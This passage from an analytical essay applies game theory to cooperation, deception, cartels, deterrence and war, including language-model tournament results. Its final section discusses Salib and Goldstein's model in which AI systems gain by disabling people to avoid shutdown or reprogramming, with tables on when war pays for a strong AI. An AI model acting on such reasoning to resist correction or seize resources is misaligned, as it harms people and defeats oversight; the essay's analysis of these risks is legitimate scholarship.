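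When the hosts and microbes evolved at about the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first but worse in the end. The hosts evolved to extort and then changed too slowly to stop, so the microbes that survived were those that cooperated. In one simulation the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that extortion could also evolve between buyers and sellers, or between rulers and subjects.

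In this model, learning quickly from results is a disadvantage. If a skill helps one side find its best reply faster while the other sticks to its demands, the side that did not change may get most of the benefit.

Exploiters in a single population can get the same advantage by recognising each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who cooperate with anyone who shares their tag, such as a badge or password, and use the score-fixing strategy on everyone else. Against pure defectors, these players take over once they make up more than 20% of the population. If their opponents also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to 69%. Victims may also learn to fake the tag, so the advantage may not last.

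Recognition is useful to cooperators too. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested 164 strategies in pairs to see which of each pair could take over a population from the other. The best at taking over were strategies trained to earn as many points as possible. The best at resisting takeover used a "handshake", an opening series of moves by which they recognise each other. Recognising one's own kind is therefore a cooperative skill that protects any group that has it, including a gang.

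### Why cooperation rewards lying

Reciprocity also depends on knowing what the other player did. In the studies above, players always know whether they have been betrayed, but real cheats may be able to hide it. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that reciprocity therefore gives cheats a reason to become good liars. When people help only those who help them, a cheat can keep getting help by hiding the betrayal, which would be unnecessary if everyone helped unconditionally.

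Their model has three types of player. Conditional cooperators pay a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, and try to help only those who help in return. Honest defectors never help and make no attempt to hide it, but cooperators still help them by mistake in a proportion s of their dealings. Deceivers never help either. They pay a cost d to disguise this, and the disguise works with probability q. A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver in a proportion q + s − qs of their dealings, and a few deceivers can spread among cooperators if:

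b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

Let b be 1.5, c 0.5, s 0.2 and d 0.2. Cooperators then earn 1.00 from each other. If the disguise works half the time, a lone deceiver among them earns 0.70 and soon dies out. If it works 80% of the time, the deceiver earns 1.06 and deceivers take over. They then run out of victims, as HARRINGTON did, but this time cooperation disappears too. The disguise now only lowers the deceivers' payoff, so honest defectors replace them.

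The outcome is better if people become more alert as deception spreads. McNally and Jackson modelled this by letting q fall from 1 when deceivers are very rare to 0 when everyone is a deceiver. With the same numbers, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both types earn 0.56, little more than half of what cooperators would earn without deceivers. Neither type dies out, because deceivers earn more than cooperators when rare and less when common.

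In this mixed population, a skill that raises the benefit b from 1.5 to 2 increases the share of cooperators to 77%, consistent with the positive-sum argument. A skill that makes lying easier, lowering d from 0.2 to 0.12, reduces the share to 55%.

If cooperation rewards deceit, more cooperative species should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, using reports of animals misleading each other. They scored each species' cooperation by giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for the young of others. Species with higher scores had significantly more reports of deception. This held after allowing for brain size, evolutionary relationships and how much researchers had studied each species. Brain size had no significant effect of its own.

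The evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the reports are anecdotes, and observers may notice deception more easily in species that have more dealings with each other. McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial support for their hypothesis. But even if the hypothesis is wrong about monkeys, their model shows a weakness in the evolutionary case. Reciprocators can deprive exploiters of victims only if they can recognise the exploiters, and skill at communicating and understanding others can help exploiters avoid recognition.

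### Tournaments between language models

Researchers have begun to repeat Axelrod's experiments with language models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with 24 places. Ten classic strategies and two language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, began with two places each. The models read the rules and the history of the match before every move. Over five phases, competitors gained or lost places according to their scores.

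When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini and GPT-4o mini both cooperated in more than 85% of their moves. GPT-4o mini went from two places to three, and Gemini stayed at two. When the chance was 75%, most matches lasted one round. Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places, and the other 8 belonged to a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting.

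In that tournament, the exploiters outlived their victims. HARRINGTON died out because successful cooperators remained to outscore it, but no cooperators survived the short matches. The remaining players defected against each other almost all the time, and no one was left to outscore them. Reciprocity can eliminate exploiters only if players expect to meet again often enough.

In a tournament with long matches, Payne and Alloui-Cros also added a player that moves at random in every phase, so that exploiters always had someone to take advantage of. Gemini rose to three places. But two exploiters that also provoked the other players still died out: the version of tit for tat that starts by defecting, and a strategy that tests its opponents with an early betrayal. Each of these tournaments took place only once, with small models that are now well out of date, so the general pattern is more informative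 than the exact numbers.

*CoopEval* (2026) reports a pattern closer to HARRINGTON's. Some language models score well in a varied population but fall behind as successful players become more common. This would happen to a model that depends on exploiting weak opponents, but a model could also fall behind for other reasons.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in advance, turned these into programs, and played them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Matches this long favour cooperation because they give reciprocators plenty of time to respond to a betrayal.

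Results also depend on how strategies pass from one generation to the next. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents could donate to each other and the top half survived each of ten generations. New agents wrote their own strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to shift strategies in one direction when rewriting them, regardless of which agents had survived. The market study therefore includes a comparison without selection, which can separate the effect of success from the effect of copying.

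## What does added skill do where interests are mostly opposed?

Reciprocators keep exploiters in check by withdrawing their cooperation, which works only if both sides lose something when cooperation ends. Two firms competing for a contract, or two armies fighting over a valley, have much less to withhold from each other. Understanding the rival better may then do little except help each side beat the other.

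Dafoe and colleagues expected gains in skill to cancel out where interests are mostly opposed, as they do when two chess players both train. Whether they cancel depends on how skill affects the outcome and on how much each side spends to win.

### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose two sides spend money or effort to win a prize of fixed value V. If A spends a and B spends b, A wins with probability:

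aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ)

The same rule divided the farmers' harvest, but here nobody produces anything. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Hirshleifer counts military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalries among such contests. The exponent m again measures how decisive effort is. Abbink explains in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that when m is extremely large, the contest becomes an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid.

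As with the farmers, if both sides become twice as effective, neither the odds nor their spending changes, and the chess comparison is right.

The positive-sum argument fails for a skill that makes the contest more decisive, meaning that it raises m, the sensitivity of the outcome to differences in spending. Suppose the prize is 100 euros. When both sides spend the same amount, spending 1% more raises a side's chance of winning by about m/4 of a percentage point, which is worth m/4 euros. Each side spends more until another 1% costs as much as it brings in, which happens at 25m euros, or mV/4 for any prize V. With m at 0.5, each side spends 12.5 euros, and together they waste 25. With m at 1, each spends 25 and they waste half the prize. With m at 2, each spends 50, which is all it can expect to win.

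Better lawyers on both sides of an inheritance dispute could leave both heirs worse off on average, if careful preparation starts to decide cases that used to be decided by luck. Each heir still wins half the time, but legal fees take more of the inheritance.

The result is the same if B owned the prize to begin with and A, the exploiter, is trying to take it. When m rises from 0.5 to 1, A's average gain after costs falls by 12.5 euros, from 37.5 to 25, and what B keeps falls by the same amount. Together they are 25 euros poorer, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

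Equal training can favour whoever was already ahead if success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a common formula of this type. If A puts in 3 units of effort and B puts in 2, it can give A a 73% chance of winning. When both become twice as effective, the difference doubles and A's chance rises to 88%. Under the ratio formula with m at 1, A's chance would be 60% both before and after.

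People in experiments often waste more than these formulas predict. Abbink reports that subjects who compete for a fixed prize regularly spend far too much, perhaps because some enjoy beating a rival.

### When a more valuable prize makes everyone poorer

A larger prize still helps both sides in this contest. When m is 1, they together waste half the prize whatever its size, so if it grows from 100 to 200 euros, each side's average profit grows from 25 to 50. But in the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to study fights between animals, a more valuable prize can leave everyone worse off.

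Pairs of animals meet over food worth V. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. Two doves get V/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets V. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other is injured, losing C, so each hawk averages (V − C)/2.

As long as an injury costs more than the food is worth, hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. *Hawks & Doves*, an online biology lesson, shows that the two types earn the same when hawks make up V/C of the population. A dove then gets V/2 from every other dove and nothing from hawks, so the average payoff is:

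(V/2)(1 − V/C)

Let C be 10. With food worth 2, hawks are 20% of the population and the average animal gets 0.8. With food worth 5, half of the animals are hawks and the average is 1.25. With food worth 8, hawks reach 80% and the average falls back to 0.8, because the increase from 5 to 8 draws in so many more hawks that the added injuries outweigh the added food.

According to *Rapid environmental change in games*, once a resource is worth more than half the cost of fighting, further increases in its value lower the average payoff. No animal can avoid this by changing its own behaviour, because one that ignored the increase while the others adapted would do no better than they do.

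If two villages learn to irrigate a valley together but neither has a secure claim to it, the irrigation makes the valley more worth fighting over. Hawks and doves earn the same as each other both before and after the change, so comparing their incomes would not show whether both had become poorer.

### When one side is stronger

The two sides seldom gain a new skill at the same time. In the contest for 100 euros with m = 1, if A's effort comes to count twice as much as B's, A wins two-thirds of the time. Each side spends 22.2 euros, slightly less than before, because the outcome is less uncertain. A's average profit rises from 25 euros to 44.4, and B's falls to 11.1.

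If B learns the skill too, both are back at 25 euros. But suppose the training costs 10 euros. A trains because that leaves A with 34.4 euros after paying for it, instead of 25. B then trains because 15 euros is better than 11.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 10 euros less than if neither had trained, because their gains in skill cancel out and each has still paid for the training.

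Differences in wealth matter as well as differences in skill. In Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the poorer side tends to gain on the richer one because a poor farmer gives up little by leaving the fields to fight for a share of a rich farmer's harvest. The two sides end up equal in the strong form of the paradox, while the gap only narrows in the weak form.

The farms with 9 and 3 hours of labour showed the strong form when m was 0.5, with each getting 4 sacks. When m is 1, they still get equal shares, 3 sacks each, but the poorer farmer spends all 3 hours on claiming. When m is 4, the richer farmer can win most of the harvest by claiming only a little harder than the poorer one. The richer farm gets 3.8 sacks and the poorer one 1.0, a more unequal ratio than the 3 to 1 in labour they started with.

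Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested these predictions with 279 people in 24 experimental sessions. Two players each divided an endowment between production and fighting, then shared their total production according to how much each had put into fighting. The experimenters ran 12 versions of the game, varying how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether people kept the same partner throughout or got a new one each round.

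People fought more when m was 4. The poorer players gained on the richer ones only where the theory predicted it. Players fought somewhat less than predicted, especially where the theory called for them to put everything into fighting and they could only err by fighting less. Durham and colleagues found behaviour much closer to self-interested play than to the cooperative solution, in which both sides would have fought as little as possible. Players with fixed partners cooperated a little more, which fits the evidence that repeated dealings help.

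The paradox does little to help cooperators. If the productive side is richer, a poorer side that fights harder can take much of what the productive side makes. A more decisive contest prevents this, but it also lets a rich exploiter overpower a poor cooperator.

A lead in skill may also have worse effects over time than in a single contest. In a model by Mehlum (2011), the winner becomes the incumbent and must defend that position against later challengers. Unequal power can then make conflict more intense, and lower costs can reduce a contender's payoff. Rivals have reason to fight harder because more is at stake than one prize.

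### Does deterrence make destructive skills cancel?

When both sides can do more damage, equal strength doesn't undo the damage if they fight. Dafoe and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence, as between nuclear powers. The Hawk–Dove game shows when this can work. Suppose the prize is worth 8 and weapons become steadily more destructive:

| Cost of losing a fight | Share of hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
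|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 40% | 16% | 2.4 |
| 80 | 10% | 1% | 3.6 |

When the harm from losing a fight is less than the value of the prize, everyone fights, and more destructive skill, such as better weapons, only increases the losses. Once the harm exceeds the prize's value, more destructive skill deters enough fights to raise the average payoff. But the harm has to reach 16 before people are as well off as they were when it was 4.

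At a cost of 80, fights are rare, but each one destroys ten times the value of the prize. A large population can absorb an occasional loss like this, but two nuclear powers may have only one such fight, so an average over many meetings is of little use to them.

The historical record is also short. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. So the absence of nuclear war is consistent with strong deterrence, but also with considerable luck.

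How much weapons deter also depends on whether larger arsenals do more damage. When fighting destroyed a fixed fraction of the farmers' harvest, the loss did not discourage them from arming. *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, compares a model in which destruction does not depend on arms spending with one in which it does. Conflict costs more in the second model, and cooperation is more likely.

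Abbink (2019) tested mutual destruction in the laboratory. In each round, two players could buy weapons, and whoever had more could pay to strike. A strike wiped out almost all the victim's ability to earn and all of its ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Deterrence was also stronger when players couldn't see each other's weapons, perhaps because a player who can count the rival's weapons knows when it is safe to attack. If so, skill at understanding an opponent may make an attack more likely. Trade between the players made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily prevent a costly arms race.

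If peace depends on rivals being evenly matched, it can be threatened when one side gains a skill first. Sheremeta studied rivals who could toss a coin for a prize instead of fighting over it. In theory, evenly matched rivals accept the coin toss, while a much stronger rival prefers to fight. In the experiment, the option of a coin toss prevented only some of the conflicts between evenly matched rivals, but it also reduced conflict between very unequal ones.

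The way rivals bargain also affects the risk of conflict. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that unequal strength made conflict more likely when the two sides made their own demands. When an outside mediator proposed the division, the balance of power did not affect how likely conflict was. A trusted mediator might therefore preserve peace when one side is stronger.

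Patience can lead to war here, although it supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a party that cares enough about the future may choose war, because winning now can weaken the rival for good. Suppose two sides dispute 100 euros a year and spend 25 each on arms, leaving 25 each. A war would cost each side 60 euros, but the winner would get the full 100 every year afterwards without having to arm. With even odds, each side would average 50 a year after the war, 25 more than in an armed peace. Those gains would exceed the cost of the war within three years, so a side has reason to attack if it looks ten years ahead, but not if it looks only one or two.

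### Cooperation against outsiders

Some groups cooperate well in order to take from everyone else. Suppose the bakeries in a town sell 100 loaves a day at 2 euros each, which just covers their costs. They agree to charge 3 euros, and sales fall to 80 loaves. The bakers gain 80 euros a day. Their customers lose 80 euros in higher prices and about 10 more because some of them give up bread they would have bought at 2 euros.

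The bakers needed cooperative skills for this. They had to find a price that suited all of them, trust each other to charge it, and notice when anyone cheated. But the 80 euros is a transfer from their customers, so the bakers are exploiters in relation to them. Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as a side effect of cooperation, but in a cartel the insiders' gain comes from that harm.

Dafoe and colleagues also cite research suggesting that pricing software could learn to keep prices high without the firms communicating. They point out that societies forbid many kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam, for similar reasons. Competition between the bakers helps the town even though each baker would be happier without it.

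Rival groups can also waste more when their members cooperate better. Suppose four people compete for 100 euros with m set to 1, either alone or in groups that split the prize equally.

| Arrangement | Total spent on the contest | Each person keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Four individuals | 75 | 6.25 |
| Two pairs whose members each decide what to contribute | 25 | 18.75 |
| Two pairs whose members do what is best for the pair | 50 | 12.50 |
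| One group of four with no rival | 0 | 25.00 |

In a loosely organised pair, each member is tempted to let the other pay for the fight, which keeps spending low. If both pairs learn to work together, they spend twice as much fighting for the same prize. Each pair still wants to learn, because if only one does, it wins two-thirds of the time and its members keep 22.2 euros each, while their rivals keep 11.1.

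Abbink's experiment in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* gives this some support. Members of competing groups could punish others in their own group after seeing what each had contributed to the contest. Spending on conflict, already high, rose further, and material losses reached almost nine times the level theory predicted. When a single group pays for something all its members can use, punishing those who don't contribute tends to make the group better off. The ability to enforce cooperation can therefore help or harm people, depending on how the group uses it.

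### Did larger groups win by cooperating?

The four-person contest shows how larger cooperative groups could come to outdo smaller ones, as Dafoe and colleagues argue from history. Joining even a disciplined pair doubles what each person keeps, from 6.25 euros to 12.50, and joining a group of four doubles it again. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that forming stable groups reduces the overall severity of conflict, even when members later fight over the winnings. But managing those internal fights takes resources, so a single group of everybody is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

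Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested what a government can add. In each of 30 rounds, ten people chose whether to produce or to prey on producers, and producers chose how much time to spend on defence. An hour of predation was 3.4 times as effective as an hour of defence. At that ratio, theory predicts that about 77% of players will prey and producers will spend about 77% of their time on defence.

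Without a government, producers often spent too little on defence, and too many players became predators. In a few rounds of one session, everyone preyed, so nobody produced anything. In other sessions, an eleventh player acted as the government and set the amount of defence for all producers, and predation almost disappeared. In theory, each person can earn about 4.4 times as much with a government as under anarchy, but less than a quarter of what they could earn if nobody needed defence.

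The government in this experiment earned the same as a producer, so it had no reason to exploit anyone. Real rulers have often been closer to stationary bandits. The experiment supports the claim that a larger unit can suppress predation among its members, but it does not show who will receive the benefits.

When one of the two pairs became disciplined, that pair won more often, but total spending on the contest rose from 25 to 33.3 euros, leaving the four people poorer on average. Someone who later looked only at the winners would see well-organised groups and might wrongly conclude that organisation had made people richer. This makes it harder to infer from history that the most cooperative groups won because they created the most value.

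Conquest causes a similar problem. Suppose one of ten villages trains a disciplined militia and conquers the other nine. A century later, a historian finds one large territory with common laws and a busy market. It is more cooperative than any of the villages had been, and its people may well trade more. But it grew by taking what others had, and the defeated villages no longer exist as separate cases for comparison. A society can also be highly cooperative and still lose, as occupied France did when its well-run tax offices served the German war effort.

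The transitions that Dafoe and colleagues list are also all towards larger units. The list leaves out empires that broke apart and large alliances that failed. A fairer test would count such failures and compare groups that merged by consent with those that grew by conquest. Without such a comparison, the historical record supports the view that cooperation within a group helps it compete, but it is much weaker evidence that spreading cooperative skill makes people in general better off.

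### What rivals still have in common

Defenders of the positive-sum argument can reply that few real conflicts are purely zero-sum. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, observes that conflict only redistributes wealth, minus whatever the struggle uses up. Both sides could avoid that loss, so even bitter enemies can have a large joint surplus to share if they would otherwise spend heavily on fighting.

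During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process. Afterwards, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line gave both a better chance of avoiding a war that neither wanted, though it did not make their interests in Cuba or Berlin any less opposed.

A modest gain from sharing can also reduce fighting. In the earlier Hawk–Dove game, with a prize of 8 and a cost of 10, hawks make up 80% of the population and the average payoff is 0.8. If two doves who share also gain 1 each by working together, and a hawk can't seize that gain, the share of hawks falls to 75% and the average payoff rises to 1.25. If the gain is 4 each, sharing yields as much as seizing the whole prize, and hawks disappear. The reply is therefore strongest where cooperation creates something that fighters can't take, and weaker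 where the parties have little left to create together, as when AI agents bargain over a nearly exhausted surplus.

In the contest for 100 euros with m at 1, two rivals who agree to spend nothing and split the prize get 50 each instead of 25. They can save more when the contest is more decisive. But if one side keeps the agreement, the other can secretly spend one euro, win the whole prize, and come away with 99 euros instead of 50. The agreement will therefore hold only if the rivals can check on each other or make cheating cost more than the 49 euros it gains.

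## When does a single betrayal pay more than continued cooperation?

Suppose two rivals under a truce compete for a new 100-euro prize each year, and one breach ends the truce for good. A rival who breaks it gains 49 euros once, but gets 25 euros instead of 50 in each later year that the contest continues. After two such years the losses total 50 euros, slightly more than the gain. Whether cheating pays depends on how likely the contest is to continue and how much the cheat cares about future income.

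### How patient cooperators have to be

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, δ (delta) is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. If a player cares equally about all rounds but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9. Impatience lowers it further. A steady payoff of R per round is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for ever. A betrayer gets T now and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as betraying if:

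R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the customary payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), δ has to be at least 0.5 for continued cooperation to pay as much as a single betrayal. If the temptation payoff T rises to 20, the minimum rises to about 0.89. For the rivals' truce (T = 99, R = 50, P = 25), it is 0.66. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments between language models, δ was 0.9 in the long matches and 0.25 in the short ones, where cooperation collapsed.

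No punishment within the game is harsher than permanent defection, so self-interested players can't sustain steady cooperation below the threshold. Above it, cooperation can last but may still fail, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect.

The condition does not include the victim's payoff, S, so a betrayal that ruins the victim is just as tempting as a mild one that brings the betrayer the same amount. This matters when T is large, because a betrayer who gets 20 has probably taken the victim's savings as well as the gains from one round.

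A new skill can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which payoffs it changes. The last column of the table shows the average number of rounds the dealings have to last, (T − P)/(R − P).

| Effect of the skill | R | T | P | Lowest δ for cooperation | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every payoff | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Raises only the reward | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
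| Raises the reward by 1 and the temptation by 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Raises the reward by 1 and the temptation by 15 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.84 | 6.3 |

Doubling every payoff leaves the threshold unchanged, so larger stakes don't in themselves make cooperation harder. Cooperation becomes harder only if the temptation grows by a larger percentage than the reward, with both measured from P. In the fourth row, both grow by half and the threshold stays the same.

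Steady growth makes cooperation easier. If all payoffs grow at a rate g each round, the next round has a weight of δ(1 + g) instead of δ. With T at 20, a player whose δ is 0.85 would betray a partner if payoffs didn't grow. If payoffs grow by 6% a round, the same player gives the next round a weight of 0.90 and does better to cooperate. Defenders of the positive-sum argument can therefore say that cooperation sustains itself as long as it keeps creating more value.

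Cooperation keeps paying more than betrayal only if the temptation to betray grows no faster than the reward for cooperating. If the temptation grows faster, a round will come when betrayal pays more. If both players can foresee that round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, or in any earlier round, so cooperation never starts. A slowdown in growth can also make betrayal pay more, even though nobody has become poorer.

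### When pooled deposits become the prize

The temptation to betray can grow especially fast when one party holds many people's money. Strangers who trade online often use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it to the seller when the goods arrive. This lets people make trades they would otherwise not risk. Each deposit may be small, but the escrow holder can steal all of them at once.

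Operators of darknet markets, hidden websites that sell mainly illegal drugs, have had this opportunity several times. Wall Street Market had more than a million customer accounts and charged sellers a commission of 2% to 6%. In April 2019 its operators took the money in escrow and in users' accounts, which American investigators put at about 11 million dollars. At a commission of 4%, they would have needed 275 million dollars in sales to earn as much. The operators of an earlier market, Evolution, disappeared in March 2015 with an estimated 12 million dollars in bitcoin. Users call this an exit scam. It differs from extortion, which leaves the victim enough to keep playing, because the operators take everything and close the market.

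Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market sells goods worth 1 million dollars a week, charges 4%, and holds each payment for two weeks. The operators earn 40,000 dollars a week and hold 2 million, which is 50 weeks' income. If they get nothing after a theft, honesty pays them at least as much as stealing only when the discount factor δ is at least 0.98. They will steal the deposits if they think the market has more than a 2% chance of closing in any week.

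If trade doubles, fees and deposits both double, so the threshold stays the same. Operators have more reason to steal when police may shut the market down, just as a stationary bandit has more reason to plunder a village he may lose. Anonymity also makes stealing more attractive, because operators can open a new market under another name. If they would earn half as much there, the old market has to last 99 weeks on average to keep them honest.

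Guarding pooled money takes a different skill from building the trust among strangers that created the pool. Customers can protect themselves by limiting how much the operators could steal. If the market holds payments for one week instead of two, the operators need to expect only 25 weeks of business for honesty to be more profitable than theft. Some markets give the buyer, the seller and the operator a digital key each and require two of the three to approve any transfer, so an operator acting alone can't take the money.

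### When the victim cannot strike back

The patience condition applies only if a betrayed player can still defect in the next round. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. No sheriff can enforce a truce, and the prospect of meeting again does not deter either of them, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

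After such a betrayal, the survivor's payoff, W, may be higher than P. The condition for cooperation then becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − W), and if W is at least as large as R, no amount of patience will sustain it.

Wars are still puzzling, because fighting uses up things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect to gain 40 on average from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon proves that such deals exist under broad conditions, and finds two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach one. States may bluff about their strength or resolve, or be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

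A large advantage from striking first can create a commitment problem. Suppose two sides dispute land worth 100, and whoever attacks first wins it 65% of the time. After losses from fighting, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either side, and no division of the land gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this problem alone often causes wars. Europe's leaders in July 1914 apparently believed that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had earlier been at peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage leaves some deals possible but makes them harder to find.

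Fearon considers a different commitment problem more common. A state that expects to lose power may attack while it is still strong. Suppose two states dispute a valley that yields 100 a year, and each values any year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so owning the valley for good is worth 1,000. A war would cost each state 200. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance from next year on.

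War this year is worth 400 to the declining state and 200 to the rising one. Splitting the income equally forever would give each 500, so both should prefer the split. But next year the declining state's 20% chance of winning would be worth no more than the cost of fighting, so it would have to accept whatever the rising state left it, which might be nothing. Even if the rising state handed over this year's entire income of 100, the declining state would get only 100 from peace, compared with 400 from attacking now. It therefore attacks out of fear of the terms of a future peace rather than an expectation of invasion.

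A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 55%, war next year would still be worth 350 to it. The rising state could prevent war by giving it the whole income for one year, which would make peace worth 415 to the declining state. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to power shifts that are too large and too rapid for such concessions.

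A concession may also itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, probably to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and a costly war followed. According to Fearon, they refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Powell gives the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria, as another example of territory that affects future bargaining power.

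Skill at understanding others does not solve this problem. The two states in the valley know each other's strength and motives perfectly, and the declining state attacks because of what it knows. A reliable way to make promises would help, as would limits on the rising state's new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

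The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks this fear made them readier to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow. But Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War, and both went to war. Monteiro and Debs add that earlier theories take economic growth as given instead of explaining it.

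### Trade or conquest between people and AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to a race between states to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. A state that expected to lose the race could not rely on its rival's promises about how it would act after winning.

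In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider conflict between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. Such systems are property under current law, so a company may shut down or reprogram an AI that pursues the wrong goals. This gives the AI a reason to disable people first, and gives people a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs multiplied by a thousand. Each side gets 3,000 if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack, but a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000. The game is played only once because the loser cannot fight back.

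A legal right not to be deleted would probably not prevent conflict between people and AIs. It benefits AIs at people's expense, and people may withdraw it later. It may also be impossible to satisfy both sides. If people could get a payoff of 3,999 by exploiting AIs without legal limits, they would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000 of it to prevent an attack. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this split to leaving the AIs alone. Together, those shares come to more than 4,000, which exceeds the amount available.

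Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce a small sale, but they could not enforce a promise never to wage war, because the winner could abolish the courts. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

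This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But discounting also caps the total value of trade, however many trades there are. If the discount factor δ is 0.999 per trade, an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. Trade is worth 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994.

That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because trades can be frequent. If each side gives next year a weight of 0.9 relative to this year, they need about 167 trades a year, and Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make billions of trades possible. The total gain from a year of trading matters more than the number of trades, and here it has to be at least a tenth of the prize for attacking.

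The model also keeps the prize fixed. An AI that attacks after 2,000 trades still gets 5,000 in total, as if it had lost the 6,000 it had already earned. More plausibly, it would keep those earnings and also seize the 6,000 that people had earned. Suppose people save everything they earn, and future trade is always worth 15,000 to the AI. The prize then grows from 5,000 to 15,000 after about 3,333 trades, and after that the AI gains more by attacking than by trading. Peace lasts only if the value of future trade grows along with people's savings.

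Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that a very capable AI could still want to trade with people. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but it is cheaper for her to pay an accountant 300 dollars than to give up 500 dollars' worth of legal work. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But the argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to take the energy and let people starve.

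Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than doing everything oneself, but not that it is better than robbing the other party. A much stronger party may gain more by taking everything. Suppose people and AIs each hold resources worth 1,000 to the AIs. Trade with people brings the AIs another 30 a year, and they value each year's gains at 0.95 times the previous year's, so future trade is worth 600 to them. In a war, the winner takes whatever survives.

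| AIs' chance of winning | Share of all resources destroyed | Value of war to the AIs | Value of peace to the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 20% | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,620 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 2% | 1,940 | 1,600 |

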